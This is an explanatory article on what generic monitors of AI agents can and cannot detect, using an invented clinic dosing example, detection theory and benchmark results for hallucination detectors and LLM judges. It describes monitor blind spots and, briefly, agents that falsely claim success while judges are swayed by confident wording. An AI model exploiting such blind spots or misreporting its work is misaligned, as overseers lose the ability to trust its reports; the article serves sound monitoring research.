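# Which errors generic monitoring of AI agents can catch and which need domain knowledge

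## What monitors of AI agents examine, and what domain meaning adds

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a task by calling tools, such as a database search or a calculator, and acting on what they return. Agents answer customers, process refunds and search scientific databases, often without anyone reading each result. Their operators therefore run a monitor, a separate program that scores the agent's work for signs of trouble and raises an alarm, blocks the output or calls a person. A generic monitor applies the same checks in every field and has no verified facts about any of them.

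A generic monitor can catch some errors from the explicit signals they produce. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) notes that timeouts, malformed responses and format violations produce such signals, whereas an answer in a valid format can still be stale, unsupported or incorrect. A wrong result that appears successful is a silent failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes one kind, in which an agent leaves its task unfinished but raises no exception, returns no error code and shows no spike in response time.

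Generic monitors have an economic appeal because a team doesn't have to build a new one for each use case. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on practitioners' views gathered for the US standards institute NIST, lists dependence on the use case among the barriers to monitoring. One workshop participant complained that every use case computed its metrics differently, which kept the team from building a common platform. A monitor that needs no domain knowledge avoids that problem, provided that the errors that matter show up in the data it reads.

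### What a trace holds

A monitor reads the trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, tool calls, tool results and outputs. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, divides a trace into spans, one for each operation, such as a call to the model, the run of a tool or a retrieval of documents. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a span must name its operation and must include an error type if the operation ended in an error. The standard recommends recording the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and why the model stopped writing. Recording the text of the messages is optional. A trace can therefore meet the standard without containing any of the values that passed between the agent and its tools. A monitor that reads such a trace can count operations and tokens and measure how long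 operations took, but it can't check whether those values are correct.

### One dose, three errors

In an invented example, an agent at a clinic calculates doses of a fictitious drug. It fetches the patient's record and then the dosing table, multiplies, and reports a dose.

In the first version, the table gives 1.5 mg per kg of body weight, and the record gives the patient's weight as "150" with no unit. The agent assumes kilograms and reports 1.5 × 150 = 225 mg. The weight is in pounds, so the patient weighs 150 × 0.4536 = 68.0 kg and the dose by that table is 1.5 × 68.0 = 102 mg, less than half of what the agent reported.

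In the second version, the weight causes no trouble because the record reads "68.0 kg". But the clinic has replaced the table with one that gives 1.0 mg per kg. The agent retrieves the withdrawn table and reports 102 mg instead of the correct 68 mg.

In the third version the 1.5 mg table is in force and the weight field is empty. The agent makes up a weight of 70 kg and reports 105 mg.

### How the generic monitors work

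Operational telemetry covers errors, response times, repeated calls and cost. Engineers writing for the CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, recommend an alert when one session costs some multiple of the agent's rolling average, and a hard block on identical consecutive tool calls. They treat cost as the first warning because an agent stuck in a loop uses up tokens. None of these measures depends on what the calls contain. *FailureAtlas* (2026) notes that a request counts as a success if it returns HTTP 200, the web's code for success, within the permitted time, whatever the content means. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who asks an agent to move an appointment but to keep the old one until a new slot is confirmed. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Every tool call can return a success code,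 so the log may show no errors.

Schema validation goes a step further and checks the form of the data. A schema specifies which fields a message must have and which types and ranges of values they may take, and a validator flags any message that doesn't conform. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, has each tool declare a schema for its inputs and lets it declare one for its outputs. If there is an output schema, the server must follow it and the client should check that it did. The method is limited by design. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft internet standard, forbids validators to accept or reject anything on grounds other than the schema and the input, and places any check against outside data beyond its scope. A schema can carry some meaning if its writer includes it. For example, a sample weather tool in OpenTelemetry's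 *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has a required field for the unit, either Celsius or Fahrenheit. A clinic could likewise require "lb" or "kg". The validator would then catch a missing unit, but not a nurse's choice of the wrong one.

Statistical monitors work on how unusual a run looks, or how unsure the model was. The simplest kind takes the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words and fires when they are low. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a fuller one. It turns each step into a list of numbers drawn from the step's text, the uncertainty of its tokens and the facts of the action (which tool, how long, whether an error came back). A small network, fitted only on healthy runs, predicts the next step, and the error of that prediction is the step's surprise, *q*. The monitor then keeps a running sum:

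*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *z*(*q*(*t*)) − *κ*)

Here *z* is the surprise on a standard scale, and *κ* is a small allowance subtracted at every step so that ordinary variation does not accumulate but a persistent shift does. The alarm sounds when the sum passes a threshold that only a chosen share of healthy runs, say 5%, would ever reach. This method measures departure from the agent's usual behavior, and when the dosing agent multiplies 150 by 1.5, the run looks the same as a healthy one. Dubey acknowledges that a wrong but well-formed number is undetectable from such telemetry "by construction" and that catching it requires an external reference.

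A groundedness check compares the answer with the documents and tool results that the agent received, and flags any claim for which it finds no support. Dubey's version for figures requires every sum of money that the agent states to appear in a tool result or to follow from tool results by arithmetic. The same rule applied to doses would catch the invented weight, because no tool returned 70. With the unit error, however, a strict checker of this kind would pass the wrong dose and flag the correct one. The wrong dose, 225, is the product of 150 and 1.5, both of which tools returned, but the correct dose, 102, also needs the conversion factor 0.4536, which no tool returned.

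Policy classifiers flag inputs and outputs that fall into a forbidden class, such as abuse or the disclosure of private data. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails as a tool of this kind that checks each agent's inputs and outputs. A dose in milligrams breaks no general content rule. If the clinic forbade all dosing advice, the classifier would flag 102 mg as readily as 225 mg.

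The last kind is the LLM judge, a language model that an operator asks to rate or flag another model's output. It can process the whole trace, and its verdict is usually recorded as a score. For example, a guide by the software vendor Honeycomb has developers attach scores for hallucination, bias and relevance to the trace, where they can query them together with cost and latency. A judge's triggers are harder to state than those of the other monitors because its only written criteria are in the prompt. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that falsely claimed success and found that judges relied on confident closing language in one benchmark and on the number of actions in another, rather than on verified changes in the state of the system. However, unlike the other monitors, a judge was trained on a great deal of text about medicine and units.

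The table runs each monitor over the three versions of the dose.

| Monitor | Pounds read as kilograms (reports 225 mg, right is 102 mg) | Withdrawn table (reports 102 mg, right is 68 mg) | Invented weight (reports 105 mg, no weight on record) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational telemetry | No signal | No signal | No signal |
| Schema validation | Signal only if the schema demands a unit | No signal | Signal only if the schema demands a weight |
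| Statistical score | No dependable signal | No dependable signal | Possible, but weak |
| Groundedness check | Passes | Passes | Signal |
| Policy classifier | No signal | No signal | No signal |
| LLM judge | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The entry for the statistical score on the invented weight is cautious because an agent may show uncertainty when it makes up a number, but the running sum stayed flat in a real fabrication that Dubey recorded. The judge's row is left open because a judge may have learned the relevant facts, but nobody has checked whether it did. It might flag a weight that has no unit, or it might find the arithmetic correct and approve the dose.

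### Domain semantics, and three different gaps

The first two columns are both nearly empty because the trace holds the characters "150" and "1.5", while the error lies in what they stand for. Domain semantics is what the values and records in a field mean: their units, reference dates, codes, permitted ranges and rules. In an accounting case from Wang and colleagues, an agent files a "sightseeing tour" as a conference activity and reimburses it. Every step in the trace completes normally, from the receipt to the payment. Only someone who knows what the company counts as a conference activity can tell that the result is wrong.

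A domain-aware monitor tests outputs against facts or rules of the field in question. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) makes the same distinction within runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks running programs against formal rules. Syntactic monitoring filters outputs for forbidden words or patterns, while semantic monitoring enforces constraints that belong to a domain. One of the paper's examples is RvLLM, a system that tests a model's responses against such constraints and has the model retry or decline to answer when a response breaks one. Facts and rules count as verified domain knowledge when they are in a form that a monitor can apply and have a named source, a version and a person who has checked them.

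"The monitor lacks domain knowledge" is too coarse a diagnosis, however, because it can cover three gaps with different remedies.

A monitor that misses the withdrawn table lacks a fact about the field, namely the decision to replace 1.5 mg per kg with 1.0 for every patient from a certain date. The clinic can record that decision once, and the monitor can then check every later dose against it.

To catch the weight entered in pounds, a monitor may need access to the source of the value rather than more domain knowledge. If the clinic's staff type in whichever unit their scale shows, a monitor can't use pharmacology to tell whether "150" means pounds or kilograms, since some adults do weigh 150 kg. It would need the intake sheet or a second weighing, which it may be unable to get for legal reasons. Rao and colleagues report, among other barriers, that activity logs can contain personal data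 that an operator cannot legally share without consent.

Suppose instead that the record service returns every weight in pounds. The missing information is then about what the tool's interface means, and one line of documentation can supply it without any knowledge of the drug or the patient. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) studies similar problems in APIs, the interfaces through which programs query one another. In one case, an agent asks a catalogue how many samples meet two conditions, using a filter name that the documentation gets slightly wrong. The API ignores that filter, counts the samples that meet the other condition alone and returns a well-formed number with a success code. No check on that response alone can reveal the fault, but extra queries can, because the number of samples that meet a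 condition plus the number that do not must equal the total. If a catalogue of 400 samples ignores a filter for liver tissue, it returns 400 for liver and 400 for everything else, which add up to 800 instead of 400.

That count test requires no knowledge of biology. It is an exact check, meaning it tests a property that every correct result must have, so a failure proves an error as long as the check's assumptions hold. Dubey's threshold is a learned check, inferred from past normal behaviour, and can raise false alarms. The count test shows that a general rule can catch an error that every generic monitor in the table misses, provided the monitor applying the rule is allowed to make its own queries.

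### Two positions

The case for relying on a capable general model as the monitor is that its training data includes many examples of pounds and kilograms, it can detect that a weight lacks a unit, and the operator doesn't have to write rules for each field. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence for this approach. They ran 32 small tasks three times each, in areas such as order processing and incident recovery, and planted a faulty decision in 72 of the 96 runs, such as picking the wrong one of two orders, skipping the policy check, or acting on an outdated observation. A general language model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, monitored the complete trace and flagged all 72 faulty runs and none of the 24 clean ones. However, a careful reader can often find these errors by comparing parts of the trace, since it contains both the request and the order records, while the dose from the withdrawn table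 contradicts nothing in its trace.

The opposing view is that catching some errors requires checked facts from outside. Dubey's statement about well-formed but wrong numbers and the misnamed filter both support this view. In a position paper, Ferrando goes further and argues, without experimental evidence, that building monitors and enforcing their verdicts must stay formal. Language models would have only a supporting role, such as drafting rules or predicting what a system will do next.

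On both views, comparing the answer with the trace exposes the invented weight. The views differ on the other two errors, partly over where the missing fact is. If the clinic changed its table last week, the new figure is in no model's training data. When a judge passes 102 mg, the operator can't tell whether it had the current table or merely detected nothing odd. A defender of the general model can reply that a good judge would look the table up, but the judge would then still need an outside fact, and it would remain unclear who had checked its source.

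## What theory says a monitor can tell apart

Suppose two clinics, North and South, run the same dosing agent. At both clinics, the agent's search tool returns a table that gives 1.5 mg per kg. North still uses that table, but South withdrew it last week and the tool still returns the old copy. For a 68.0 kg patient, the agent reports 102 mg at both clinics, which is the right dose at North but the wrong one at South.

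A monitor that reads only the traces receives identical text from both clinics, so it must give both the same verdict. It either passes the dose and misses the error at South, or flags the dose and raises a false alarm at North. Randomizing the verdict doesn't help. A monitor that flags such traces with probability *p* has a false-alarm rate of *p* and a miss rate of 1 − *p*. These add up to 1 for any *p*, so the monitor does no better than a coin toss.

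The argument applies to any monitor, from a simple script to a very capable model. *The Agent Knew* (2026) proves a version that also covers monitors with access to the agent's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. The proof compares two worlds that share the task, the tools and the random seed but differ in one decisive fact. Until that fact appears in the agent's context, the context has the same distribution in both worlds, and so do the activations, because the context and the model's fixed weights determine them. Until then, every monitor has an AUROC of 0.5, meaning it ranks a random wrong run above a random correct one only half the time. Ferrando notes that a monitor can observe only a model's outputs and a few internal signals, such as probabilities. At South, even full access to the model's internal state would not help, because the agent has received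 no sign that the table is out of date.

### When correct and wrong runs overlap

Most wrong results differ at least a little from correct ones. A weight in pounds is usually a larger number than the same weight in kilograms, so a large number is some evidence of an error when kilograms are expected. Statisticians treat deciding whether a result is wrong as a hypothesis test, and *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) treats detecting a language model's false statements the same way.

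Let *P*₀ be the probability distribution of traces from correct runs and *P*₁ the distribution of traces from wrong ones. Let *A* be the set of traces on which a monitor raises an alarm. Its false-alarm rate is *P*₀(*A*) and its miss rate is 1 − *P*₁(*A*), so

false-alarm rate + miss rate = 1 − (*P*₁(*A*) − *P*₀(*A*)).

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest value that *P*₁(*A*) − *P*₀(*A*) can take for any set *A*. It follows that

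lowest possible sum = 1 − TV.

A monitor reaches this minimum if it flags exactly the traces that are more probable under *P*₁ than under *P*₀. If the two distributions are identical, TV is 0 and the sum can't fall below 1, as with the two clinics. If they don't overlap, TV is 1 and a perfect monitor exists.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) states the same bound as a ceiling of ½ + ½TV on balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong runs a monitor flags and the share of correct runs it passes. Xu acknowledges that the inequality is classical. The bound also covers monitors that combine many tests, as Li and colleagues' approach does, because the combined verdict still depends only on the data the tests use.

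### Unit errors as a worked example

The figures below are an illustration with assumed distributions, and nobody measured them in a clinic. Suppose that the correct values of some quantity are log-normal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. A unit error that multiplies each value by *k* moves the bell curve by ln *k* and leaves its width unchanged. The best cut-off lies halfway between the two curves, which gives

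TV = 2Φ(ln *k* / 2*σ*) − 1,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

With *σ* = 0.25, about 95% of correct values lie within a factor of 1.6 of the median. For a median weight of 75 kg, that range is 46 to 122 kg, which is plausible for adults. With *σ* = 0.6, the factor is 3.2, which is closer to the spread of weights at a clinic that also treats children.

| Error | *k* | Lowest sum of error rates, *σ* = 0.25 | Lowest sum of error rates, *σ* = 0.6 |
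|---|---|---|---|
| Grams read as kilograms | 1,000 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Pounds read as kilograms | 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Short tons read as metric tonnes | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

A monitor that checks one value at a time can catch nearly every thousandfold error. It can catch few 10% errors, because the wrong values look almost exactly like correct ones. The pounds error falls in between, and whether a monitor can catch it depends on how much patients differ.

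Even the 0.11 is less useful than it looks, because wrong records are usually rare. With a median of 75 kg and *σ* = 0.25, the best cut-off is 111 kg, where the false-alarm rate and the miss rate are both 5.7%. Suppose a clinic has 100,000 records and one in 1,000 is in pounds. The monitor flags 94 of the 100 wrong records and about 5,700 of the 99,900 correct ones, so staff would check about 62 alarms for each error they found.

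The clinic could raise the cut-off to 162 kg, so that only one correct record in 1,000 triggers an alarm. The monitor would then flag 53 wrong records and 100 correct ones. A third of its alarms would be true, but it would miss almost half of the errors, including the "150" in the original example.

That "150" also shows why the trace alone isn't enough to judge whether a record is wrong. Under the same assumptions, a reading of 150 is 43 times as probable if the record is in pounds as it is if the record is in kilograms. The chance that this record is in pounds is only 4% if one record in 1,000 is in pounds, but 83% if one in ten is. The right response therefore depends on how often staff use the wrong unit, which the trace doesn't show.

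### Why a monitor falls short of the bound

A monitor can set a cut-off at 111 kg only if someone has given it the distribution of patients' weights. Xu therefore splits a monitor's shortfall from perfect balanced accuracy into an irreducible part, a part due to missing knowledge and a part due to unused signal.

In the weight example with *σ* = 0.25, the best possible balanced accuracy is 94.3%, so 5.7 points of error are irreducible. A schema validator that only requires a positive number passes every record and scores 50%. Of its 50-point shortfall, the other 44.3 points come from missing knowledge, since no rule it can apply separates pounds from kilograms. A language model that had learned what adults weigh but scored only 80% would be losing 14.3 points by failing to use information available to it.

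This split matters for reading experiments, because a miss doesn't prove that the error was invisible. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, had AI agents write programs for five kinds of task, along with runtime checks to test what the programs relied on. They then changed the environment so that some of the programs failed. In four of the five domains, the checks written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed between 52% and 89% of the failures. But most of the misses disappeared when the researchers added checks on 32 statistical relations in the execution records, even when they chose the relations at random. The records had therefore contained evidence of failure that the original checks didn't examine. Telling Codex that it would be called back only if a check failed also helped. With new programs, its misses fell from 69% to 6% in an arcade game and from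 95% to 0% in a set of office tasks.

### The test oracle problem

Software testers ran into the problem of missing knowledge decades before language models. They call a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, so it misses no errors. They call it complete if it accepts all correct behaviour, so it raises no false alarms. In general, no oracle can be both sound and complete.

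The test oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining a procedure that can tell whether a program's output is correct. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker described programs that people write to find an answer they don't know, which leaves them nothing to compare the output with. The operator of a dosing agent is in the same position, because an operator who already knew the correct dose for each patient wouldn't need the agent.

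Barr and colleagues classify oracles by where their information comes from. An implicit oracle relies on general facts, such as that a crash is nearly always an error. It needs no domain knowledge and applies to almost any program, which makes it the predecessor of the generic monitor. One exception is a program built to find crashes, which is supposed to cause them. A specified oracle compares behaviour with a formal statement of what the program should do, but such statements are often missing or quickly go out of date.

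A derived oracle takes its information from other material, such as documentation, earlier versions or past runs. The tool Daikon, for example, starts with a set of candidate rules and discards any that an observed run breaks. People don't have to write the rules, but they still have to check them. Barr and colleagues cite a study in which people misclassified half of the incorrect rules that Daikon had inferred from Java programs.

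Automated fact-checking has a similar difficulty. In *SoK*, a review of 121 works, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can verify such a system without first stating what a correct verdict would be. Most systems return a label without recording which document settled the question, so a reader can't tell a confident mistake from a correct answer.

### Checking results against each other

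A tester who lacks the right answer can still check whether several answers are consistent with each other. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed doing this systematically. A metamorphic relation is a condition that must hold between the results of several runs of the same program. In a simple example from Barr and colleagues, if a program computes e^*x*, its results for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1. The tester can check this without knowing the correct value of either result.

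Chen and colleagues apply the idea to a program that finds the shortest path through a network. For a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a path is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from *x* to *y* must equal the distance from *y* to *x*. If the program returns two different distances, at least one is wrong. The count test on the sample catalogue is another metamorphic relation.

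A broken relation doesn't show which result is wrong. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a faulty program solves three equations correctly. When they swap two of the equations, which should not change the solution, the program reports that there is no solution. The test exposes a fault in the program even though the original answer was right. An operator who blocked every answer that failed such a test would sometimes block a correct one.

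An answer can also satisfy a relation and still be wrong, and this failure matters more for unit errors. A dose proportional to weight must double when the weight doubles. The dosing agent reports 225 mg for "150" and would report 450 mg for "300", so it passes this test even though it reads both numbers in the wrong unit. The error multiplies both doses by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. A relation can expose the error only if it compares the value with something that the error doesn't change in the same way.

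Chen and colleagues say that finding useful relations generally requires knowledge of the problem, though often only a little. The network test, for example, requires knowing only that links work in both directions. The researchers also designed the method for programs already in use, provided that test runs don't modify live data. So a monitor can safely repeat an agent's search, but it can't test a refund by issuing it again.

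### Learning what is correct from examples

If nobody can write down what correct means, a detector might learn it from examples. Dubey's statistical monitor does this and is fitted only on healthy runs. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) analyses an idealised version of the task.

The paper's formal model has a list of candidate worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. One of them is the actual world, but the detector isn't told which. Let *K* be the set of statements that are true in the actual world, and *G* the set of statements that the language model produces. The language model hallucinates if *G* contains anything outside *K*. At each step the detector receives one true statement, may check whether particular statements are in *G* a finite number of times, and then guesses whether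 the language model hallucinates. An adversary chooses *K*, *G* and the order in which the detector receives the true statements, but must eventually present all of them. The detector succeeds if all its guesses are right from some step onwards, even if it can't identify that step.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can always succeed if and only if the actual world can be identified from true statements alone. A detector that has identified the world can compare the model's statements with it. Conversely, a working detector can identify the world from a list of candidates. For each candidate that fits the examples so far, it checks whether a model producing exactly that candidate's statements would hallucinate. It picks the first candidate in the list for which the model would not.

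Identification often fails because true examples never rule out a candidate world that contains all the true statements and some false ones. An invented case, based on a classic argument by the computer scientist E. Mark Gold, illustrates this. A clinic uses numbered drug codes. Either all codes are valid, or only the codes from 1 up to some number *n* are, and the agent uses every code. The adversary presents code 1 repeatedly until the detector guesses that the agent hallucinates. The detector must eventually guess this, because it would be true if code 1 were the only valid code. The adversary then does the same with code 2, then code 3, and so on. The full sequence contains every code, so it is a legitimate presentation of the world in which all codes are valid and the agent makes no errors, yet the detector wrongly guesses infinitely many times that the agent hallucinates.

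Correct examples can be enough for detection when the possible worlds have a simple enough structure. Suppose that the true statements are the multiples of some unknown whole number. The greatest common divisor of the examples settles on that number after finitely many steps, so the case meets Karbasi and colleagues' condition for success. They give it as a case where detection is impossible, but that seems to be a mistake, and it doesn't affect their theorem.

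Labelled errors change the result. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed for any countable list of worlds if it receives every possible statement in turn, each labelled true or false by an expert. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as the model produces a statement that an expert has labelled false. It therefore catches only errors that are already labelled, and the guarantee depends on experts eventually labelling every statement. The paper leaves open how many labels a detector would need in practice and what happens when some labels are wrong.

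Karbasi and colleagues argue that the negative result strongly indicates that detection is even harder in practice, because their setting has clean data, unlimited computation and no ambiguous statements. They say the result also holds for examples drawn at random. But the theorem requires a detector that is eventually always right in every candidate world. A monitor that missed 5% of wrong doses could still be useful, even though it would fail that standard. The theorem also concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, whereas a clinic needs to know whether a particular dose is wrong.

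The positive result is also too optimistic because *K* is fixed. At South, the set of correct doses changed the day the clinic withdrew its table, so an expert's labels from the month before would mark 102 mg as correct.

A detector can learn from correct examples what is normal, but not which departures from normal are errors. This is the part of the theory most likely to carry over, and Cao and colleagues' results fit it. They built a general monitor from 20 normal runs of each program and tested it on two arcade games and a task of scaling a computing service. It missed 0% to 18% of failures, but it also raised alarms on 52% to 69% of the programs that still worked after the environment changed. A simple rule that checked whether the program was still achieving its goal missed 7% to 9% of failures and raised alarms on at most 11% of the working programs.

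### Three ways to make a hidden error visible

If an error leaves no usable sign in the trace, an operator can let the monitor make extra queries, or give it an independent reference or a constraint from the task's domain.

Extra queries help only when they obtain evidence that the original run didn't produce. Xu tested this with monitors that had to judge whether an assistant had given a user someone else's data. When told to imagine how the assistant would have answered if the other person's data had been different, the monitors had a balanced accuracy of 50.4%, no better than chance. When the system actually reran the request with different data and the monitors had a rule for comparing the two answers, they reached 90.0%. A monitor at South that repeats the agent's search gets no new evidence, because the search returns the withdrawn table again.

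An independent reference is a value or record from another source, such as a second weighing or the pharmacy's own list of current tables. In Xu's experiment, monitors that had the correct stored value and a comparison rule made no errors. Monitors with the stored value but no rule reached only 68.2%, so having the right value wasn't enough. *The Agent Knew* tested a gate that fetches the decisive fact before the agent acts, and found that models differ in how well they use that fact. Gemma-4, monitoring its own actions, reached an AUROC of 0.96, while gpt-oss reached 0.78, barely above the 0.76 of a placebo.

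Even an imperfect reference can help. Suppose the monitor has each patient's weight from the previous visit, and correct weights vary around it with *σ* = 0.05. The lowest sum of error rates then falls from 0.11 to almost zero for the pounds error, and from 0.85 to 0.34 for a 10% error. This works only if the reference doesn't share the error, because if a nurse entered the earlier weight in pounds too, the two records will agree.

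A constraint from the field gives the monitor knowledge it lacked, so it can make better use of the trace it already has, without new data about the case. For example, if the clinic sets a maximum single dose of 150 mg, a monitor can flag the 225 mg dose caused by the unit error. It would still pass the 102 mg dose from the withdrawn table, because that dose is within the limit at both North and South.

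## Tests of hallucination detectors and AI judges on labelled outputs

Researchers measure how close working detectors come to these limits by running them on outputs already known to be right or wrong. Most report the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The definition of "wrong" varies between tests. An output may contradict a reference answer, add information that isn't in its source document or leave a database in the wrong state, and a detector built for one of these problems can be useless for another.

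### Semantic entropy

When a language model makes up an answer, it often makes up a different one if asked again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this to build a detector that needs no knowledge of the subject. In their example, a model repeatedly asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

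The detector has the model answer a question several times, usually ten, and changes only the random seed. A second language model then sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The detector adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group *c* to get *p*(*c*), and calculates

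semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*).

The result is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it grows as they spread across more meanings. If the model's provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the share of answers in each group can replace *p*(*c*).

Suppose the dosing agent finds an empty weight field and runs ten times. It invents 70 kg five times, 75 kg three times and 80 kg twice, which gives doses of 105, 112.5 and 120 mg and a semantic entropy of 1.03. If the record instead has a weight of "150" in pounds, which the agent reads as kilograms, it reports 225 mg all ten times. With the withdrawn table, it reports 102 mg all ten times. The entropy is 0 in both cases, as it would be if the agent gave the correct dose every time. Repeating the run can't expose either error because every run starts from the same misleading record.

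Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and school arithmetic, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its AUROC averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated over exact wordings, 0.698 for asking the model how likely its answer was to be true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states. The classifier did worse on question sets it had not seen in training.

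The researchers withheld the passages that contained the answers, because models given those passages made too few mistakes to study. Their figures therefore apply to answers from memory. An agent that works from retrieved records can fail in ways this test did not cover.

The method also raises some false alarms. A model asked when a television company launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The detector put these in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer.

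Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They exclude errors that a model repeats from its training data, falsehoods that its training rewarded, and systematic failures of reasoning. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review for clinicians, is less careful and describes semantic entropy as ready to serve as a safety gate in clinical workflows. At the clinic in the example, such a gate would stop the invented weight but let the other two wrong doses through.

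### Errors that a model repeats

The exclusion matters more if many errors repeat and other generic methods can't catch them. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's most probable answer to each question and randomly sampled 15 more. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same, and inconsistent otherwise. They then compared detectors on equal numbers of each kind of error, for every combination of four models and two question sets. The table gives the range of AUROC over the eight combinations.

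| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's own estimate that its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier on the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal states | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

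The sharp drop in semantic entropy's score follows almost directly from the definition, since an error that never varies has an entropy near zero. The score can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary and so get higher entropy than the errors. The other rows are more informative, because word probabilities and the model's own estimate also get much worse, although neither relies on comparing samples.

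The classifier also loses accuracy on these stubborn errors, but it stays well above chance. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it describes detectors based on internal states as fundamentally failing on them. Most operators can't use this classifier, though, because it needs access to the model's internals and at least several hundred answers already marked right or wrong.

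A second model helps catch errors because different models tend to make different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%. An operator can use this check without knowing anything about the subject. It works for facts that one model has learned wrongly, but two models given "150" with no unit may well both read it as kilograms.

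Estimates of how common repeated errors are vary widely, partly because studies define them differently. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B gave the same output in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on one question set. In *The Detectability Gap* (2026), Darshan, A and colleagues drew only three samples and counted an error as repeated if at least two agreed. By this looser standard, 16% to 77% of hallucinations were repeated errors, depending on the model and the questions.

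Whether a wrong answer is repeated depends on the model as well as the question. Darshan and colleagues looked at 347 questions that two models, LLaDA and Dream, both got wrong. On 181 of them, LLaDA repeated its wrong answer while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. All four models in the study had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) varied the prompts and found that most errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, persisted under every prompt. Errors on Med-HALT, a medical test, were much more random, which suggests that the models were guessing. Uncertainty scores may therefore work better on medical questions answered from memory than on popular misconceptions.

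In Tan and colleagues' tests with Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. If this trend continues in newer models, which the tests don't cover, uncertainty scores will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

### Comparing an answer with its source

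A groundedness check splits an answer into separate claims and compares each one with the agent's sources, whether or not the agent would give the same answer again. These checks often use a model trained to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. *HalluScan* (2026) notes that the result depends on how well the checker splits the answer into claims and finds the evidence for them.

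Detectors' accuracy varies a great deal with the material they check. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports that Qwen3-32B, an open model, had an average balanced accuracy of 77.6% on LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 sets of claims that people have checked against source documents. Random guessing would score 50%. The model scored 85.9% on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents, but only 60.2% on ExpertQA, whose questions come from specialists in many fields.

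*Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports a similar spread for a newer detector, with a median AUROC of 0.823 over six groundedness sets and 0.755 on the hardest. Rewording the check to ask specifically about faithfulness to the source raised the AUROC on RAGTruth from 0.788 to 0.880. The detector also tended to flag one reply that mentioned an invented report only to point out that the source didn't contain it.

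An operator also needs to know how many alarms are correct and how many errors the detector misses. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), 80.8% of the flagged answers contained a hallucination, compared with 34.9% of all answers in the test. The detector missed 203 answers that human annotators had marked as hallucinated.

On short news summaries, general models have come close to human annotators. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash whether summaries in two datasets contained anything that the articles didn't support. The models matched the existing human labels in 86% to 89% of cases. This agreement is weaker evidence of skill on the larger dataset, where a checker that passed every summary would score 81.6%.

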